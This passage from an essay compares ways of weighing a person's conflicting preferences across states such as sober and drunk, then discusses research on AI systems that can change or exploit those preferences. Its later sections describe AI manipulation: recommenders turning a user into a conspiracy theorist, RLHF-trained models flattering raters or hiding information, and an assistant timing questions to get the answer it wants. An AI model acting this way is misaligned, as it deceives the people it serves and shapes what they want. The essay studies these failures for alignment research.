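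The conditions they have in mind may affect what someone chooses but should not affect how a planner acting for her evaluates the result. Examples are the time of the choice and an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. They treat hunger, by contrast, as part of the outcome. To separate the two kinds of condition, they ask what would change if the planner made the choice. A red car is still red if the planner picks it for her. But "a drink that she chose at nine" becomes a drink that someone else chose, so the planner can no longer learn anything about it from her own choices. This supports economists' usual assumption that only the state in which a person experiences an outcome can change its worth.

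The rule never ranks options in a circle. Suppose a person never chose beer when water was available, never chose cider when beer was available, and never chose water when cider was available. Offered all three, she could not choose any of them, but she has to choose one, so this pattern is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that makes more comparisons will sometimes overrule the person, by declaring that a menu contained something better than the option she chose from it.

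If her choices within each state follow a single ranking, and she could face any menu in any state, then *x* is better than *y* under this rule exactly when she ranks *x* above *y* in every state. The rule then gives the same results as a unanimous vote among several evaluators, without assuming that she has more than one.

This rule cannot rank any of the options when two states reverse every pair. In the earlier example, rested raters rank practical steps (A) first, a mixture of steps and sympathy (B) second and sympathy alone (C) last, while distressed raters rank them in the opposite order. The rule therefore counts all three replies as optimal. It could exclude a fourth reply only if at least one of these three ranked above it in both states. For example, the rule would exclude a reply that misread the question, because all three would rank above it in both states.

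Recording more states can only reduce the number of pairs the rule can rank, because every state must agree. If the rankings in different states were unrelated, two states would agree on half of all pairs, and five would agree on one pair in sixteen. Real rankings probably overlap much more. Bernheim and Rangel show that when conditions differ only slightly, the rule gives nearly the same answers as an ordinary utility function.

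### Discarding choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel would ignore choices in which a person misperceives her options because she is not paying attention, forgets something important or wrongly predicts the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and this does not show that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel would accept several kinds of evidence for such a mistake, including the person's own statement that she misunderstood, a test of what she knew, or findings from neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's predictions of reward, so choices made away from those cues are a better guide to what an addicted person wants.

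This provision lets the rule settle more cases, but it brings back the question of which state to trust. Suppose a test shows that at nine the drinker has forgotten that she works on Friday. If we discard her drunk choice, only her sober one is left, and under the rule she should stop. But if projection bias makes her underestimate at six how much she will enjoy a third drink, we should discard her sober choice too, and then we have none. If she is fully informed at both times, we keep both choices and the rule doesn't settle the matter.

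Analysts will also disagree about what counts as an error. Some may think that people choose best at a distance from temptation, and others that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel do not think that a person can settle this by choosing which of her choices should count. She would have to make that choice in advance, at a distance from the reward, so it cannot show that distance improves her judgement. A choice about that choice would have the same problem. The argument applies equally to a self-binding directive that someone signs when she is well.

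Following the majority of her states would not avoid the problem. An analyst could count the hours she spends in each state or the number of times she faces the choice in it, and the two counts might produce different majorities. She might also judge best in a state she is rarely in.

Bernheim has since said in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that his views have changed considerably and that he no longer agrees with every position he has taken. He lists the 2009 article among his earlier work.

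### Bargaining between states

A unanimous vote ignores how strongly a person prefers one option to another in each state. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that takes this into account. For each option, we work out how much each party gains compared with having no agreement, and multiply the gains. We then choose the option with the largest product.

If we treat the rested and distressed states as the parties, and assume that no agreement means no reply, which is worth zero in both, the scores from the earlier example give:

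| Reply | Gain when rested | Gain when distressed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.8 | 23.04 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

B wins, although pooled labels without mistakes would put A first.

The product doesn't require anyone to compare a point in one state with a point in the other. Suppose a point in the distressed state counts for only a hundredth as much. The weighted average is then slightly higher for A (3.0) than for B (2.9). But all the products shrink by the same factor, so B is still the bargaining solution. This partly answers Schelling's doubt that anyone could compare or add the utilities of one person's selves.

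The sizes of the scores within each state still matter, though the zeros in this example make that hard to see. B would win even if it were worth only 0.2 in both states, because A and C each score zero in one state and so have a product of zero. Nash dealt with such cases by letting the parties agree to a lottery. A coin toss between A and C is worth 2.5 on average in each state, for a product of 6.25. That beats a B worth 0.2, whose product is 0.04, but loses to the original B.

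The result also depends on the no-agreement point. If the system sends A unless both states accept something else, the rested state would lose 0.2 points by switching to B, so no bargain is possible and the system sends A.

In the drinker's case, the main difficulty is that bargaining favours whichever state already controls what happens without an agreement. At six o'clock she gives stopping 10 and a third drink 6, and at nine she reverses the scores. If no agreement is worth zero at both times, each option has a product of 60. Stopping on alternate Thursdays averages 8 at each hour, so its product of 64 makes it the best bargain. In the bar, however, no agreement means that she orders another drink. Stopping would then lose 4 points by her nine o'clock scores, which leaves nothing to negotiate. If she has already told the barman to refuse her, no agreement means stopping, and any change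 would lower her six o'clock score.

Someone also has to decide how many parties there are, because Nash's rule doesn't determine whether her sober judgements on Thursday and Friday count as one party or two. If Friday morning counts as a third party with the same scores as six o'clock, the best bargain is to stop every week, with a product of 10 × 10 × 6 = 600. Alternating gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

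In *The self-unalignment problem*, Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar discuss bargaining between a person's parts and see a further risk when the parts have different beliefs. They cite a theorem by Andrew Critch, which shows that a machine serving several parties as efficiently as possible must, over time, give more weight to the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. This is because each party is willing to give up influence in futures it considers unlikely.

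Suppose the drinker's sober and drunk judgements start with equal weight. At six, sober, she thinks there is an 80% chance that a third drink will ruin Friday. At nine, drunk, she thinks there is a 20% chance. If she has the drink and Friday is ruined, her sober judgement will have four times the weight of her drunk one. Kulveit and Hadshar find this "somewhat cruel". A person may predict badly when she is drunk, but that doesn't make what she cares about then less important.

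### A committee that can refuse trades

The AI researcher John Wentworth has argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. A committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, has no utility function as a whole, but it can avoid exploitation by refusing any trade that makes a member worse off. This counters a common argument for having a single utility function, which is that anyone without one can be exploited, like the traveller who keeps paying to swap one holiday for another.

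Suppose the drinker had such a committee, with a sober member and a drunk member who both vote on every trade. If she is due to have a two-drink evening, the sober member vetoes a swap for a three-drink evening. If she is due to have a three-drink evening, the drunk member vetoes the opposite swap. The committee isn't indifferent between the evenings, because a small payment would persuade an indifferent person to swap but would not overcome either veto. The committee also accepts only trades that leave both members at least as well off, so no series of trades can exploit it by returning it to where it started with less money.

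The real drinker has no such protection, because she makes each decision using only the preferences she has at that moment. A bar could charge her £2 at six to cancel her third drink and £2 at nine to restore it, and repeat this every Thursday. An assistant could prevent this by asking her at both six and nine before making either payment.

But a committee that considers each trade separately will miss some good deals. Suppose one change would give the sober member 3 points and take 1 from the drunk member, and a second change would do the reverse. The committee would reject each change, although the two together would give each member a net gain of 2 points. The members could get these gains by agreeing in advance to accept any change that raises their total points. The committee would then be maximising that total, which is a single utility function. So although the committee can avoid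 exploitation without a single utility function, it may have to adopt one to avoid missing such gains.

One reader of Wentworth's argument hoped that it would make AI systems easier to control, because one member of the committee could veto any plan to stop people from switching the system off. Another reader pointed out that someone would still have to design that member with a utility function that reliably rejected such plans.

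### When the AI can change the person

All these rules take the person's states as given. An assistant that can change her state can also produce the agreement it needs between her judgements. For example, it could get the drinker drunk before six o'clock so that her judgements at six and nine match.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI whose actions can change both the world and a person's *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same event differently in different states. If no policy is best according to all the reward functions she could come to have, someone has to decide which of those functions the AI should serve.

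In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. He returns to his former views if the AI stops. Suppose he always rates being left alone at 0. An AI that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each of three steps will show him conspiracy theories every time, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0. They argue that recommendation systems that learn to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

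Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate his life at −10 per step. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

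| Objective | Judgement the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It does so even if it acts only once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | It makes Derek a poet |
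| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she changes | In most of the examples, it can only do nothing |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It offers clickbait, which pleases users briefly and then loses their trust |
| Privileged | One that someone selects in advance | Someone must select it, and it can still make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | All of them, compared with doing nothing | With Bob, it can only do nothing |

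The usual form of RLHF is close to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after reading it. A language model can therefore score well by flattering them or hiding information. The initial-reward objective can also give an AI a reason to manipulate people, even though the AI gains nothing from changing the judge. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers by chance, an AI with this objective will turn him back into one.

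Changing how far ahead the AI plans is not a reliable solution either. Converting Bob yields a gain only from the third step, so an AI that plans one or two steps ahead has no reason to do it. But clickbait yields a gain immediately and does its damage later, so an AI avoids it only if it plans further ahead.

ParetoUD is the proposal most like the Persian rule. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The AI must then choose an allowed policy for which no allowed alternative is better by one reward function without being worse by another. But the first requirement gives a veto to states that might exist only because of the AI. Suppose the AI could help Bob by filtering out conspiracy theories that other people send him. Bob would object to the filter if he were a conspiracy theorist, so the AI could not use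 it, even if Bob would never become one without the AI.

The objective also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the drinker's assistant does nothing at nine, she has a third drink, but if it had already booked a taxi at six, doing nothing at nine means she goes home. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define in practice, and think designers should be especially cautious when it is.

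They also point out that the scores alone are not enough to tell whether an influence is bad. Suppose the AI were offering Bob exercise classes, which he hated until he had tried one. The scores could be the same, but many people would want the AI to persist. Someone has to judge which influences are legitimate, and the model provides no way to do so. It cannot even directly represent Bob's views about which changes to himself he would welcome.

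The examples are deliberately tiny. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how each action would change the person. Since the objectives fail even then, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a lack of information is not the only difficulty.

### Choosing when to ask

A learner may be able to influence what a person says she wants without changing her state, by choosing when to ask. On a normal Thursday the drinker will be sober at six and drunk at nine whatever her assistant does, and the assistant can ask at either time. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why it might choose the time for the wrong reasons.

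He imagines an agent that thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or that it ought to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask people first. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for a cake. If it asks, it will do whatever it is told. If its designers make it judge those later actions by its present, undecided values, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. That is less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it doesn't ask.

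The designers can correct this by making the agent judge its later actions by the values it will have then, which raises the worth of asking to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But the problem returns if the agent can predict the answer. If it knows that people will say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent has a reason not to ask.

When people's answers depend on their state, the learner can also choose when to ask. Armstrong mentions timing questions for when people are particularly tired or particularly alert. Suppose the drinker's assistant thinks it equally likely that she wants to stop or wants a third drink. Helping her stop would achieve only 1 unit of value if she wants to stop, because she would argue with it at nine. Ordering the drink would achieve 3 if she wants it. If the assistant asks at six, it expects her to say "stop" and will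 get 1 unit. If it never asks, it orders the drink and expects 1.5. If it asks at nine, it expects her to say "another" and will get 3. So it waits until she is drunk to ask, without telling her anything false or buying her a drink.

Armstrong proposes that such a learner should satisfy a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". It may learn from an answer, but no action it takes may shift its beliefs about its values in a direction it can predict. If the assistant can already predict with certainty what the drinker will say at nine, hearing her say it should not change those beliefs.

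This removes the reason to wait, but it also means the assistant learns nothing from answers it can predict, such as "stop" at six and "another" at nine. It must already have a view about how much each of her states should count, because it cannot get one by asking her. Armstrong also requires the condition to hold whatever other facts the learner might discover. He acknowledges that he doesn't know how to build an agent that meets it, and that it may be too strict to be useful.

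Armstrong's more practical proposal is to compensate the agent whenever its values change. If the assistant expects 1.5 units under its present values and 3 after she says "another", it loses 1.5 units for making the change, so it gains nothing by waiting until nine. But it would also gain nothing by asking at six, so its designers would have to give it a separate reason to ask at all. They would also have to choose when it asks, because her answer still depends on the time. Another drawback, he notes, is that the agent would sacrifice anything it expects to value later for a tiny gain now.

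### Requests, parts and roles

In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Hadshar argue that alignment researchers cannot leave the question of how AI should handle conflicts within a person until later, because existing systems already have to handle them in some way. Researchers often assume that a capable AI will know how to do this. Kulveit and Hadshar describe a person as several parts that have different goals but share a picture of the world, together with a process that turns those goals into actions.

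An AI that serves the result of this process may harm some of the parts. If someone asks it to make her more productive, it might do so by making her care less about her friends and family. An AI that serves the parts may overrule the person's actual decisions. If she asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner, the AI might book somewhere horrible to cause a quarrel, because it has worked out that she would leave him after long enough reflection.

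One reader of the essay suggested that an AI should do what people say and avoid causing damage, since damage is easier to define than human values. Another replied that people disagree about damage too, for example over whether some kinds of plastic surgery harm the body. A simpler problem is that one person's instructions can conflict, as when the drinker tells her assistant to call a taxi and later to order a drink.

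Kulveit and Hadshar criticise other proposals as too vague to use in training an AI, but their own is no more specific. They hope for a theory of how smaller agents interact with the larger agent they form, which might explain how a person's parts relate to the whole.

Carroll and colleagues observe that people manage to help one another without such a theory, and they hope that AI assistants can find similarly acceptable compromises. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues published in 2024, suggests a way to describe what is acceptable. It argues that preferences change too much with time and context to be the target for a general assistant, and that an AI system should instead follow the norms of its role. A narrow system would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would try to do what a good assistant does. The paper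 also argues that everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its standards, which could differ between systems.

The question for the drinker would then be what a good assistant does when someone books a taxi and later wants to stay. A human assistant might remind her why she booked it, ask whether she is sure and then cancel it. The same assistant might refuse to send her boss an angry email until the morning. If she had hired a coach to help her drink less, she might expect the coach to argue harder. None of this requires anyone to know how many evaluators she has. Lang proposed an advisor in 2025 that supports a user's dominant perspective but lets her challenge it, which can be seen as an attempt to define one such role in detail.

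But a norm can implicitly favour one state. Holding the email until morning leaves the final decision to her sober judgement, while cancelling the taxi leaves it to her drunk judgement. People who disagree about which state should decide are likely to disagree about what a good assistant would do. Negotiation might produce a compromise, but the bar's owner and the assistant's developer also have a stake in the outcome, and their interests may differ from hers. The Persian procedure would require the negotiators to reconsider their standards drunk, but they will probably be sober, rested and fed when they meet, so the standards they agree on may favour people in that condition.
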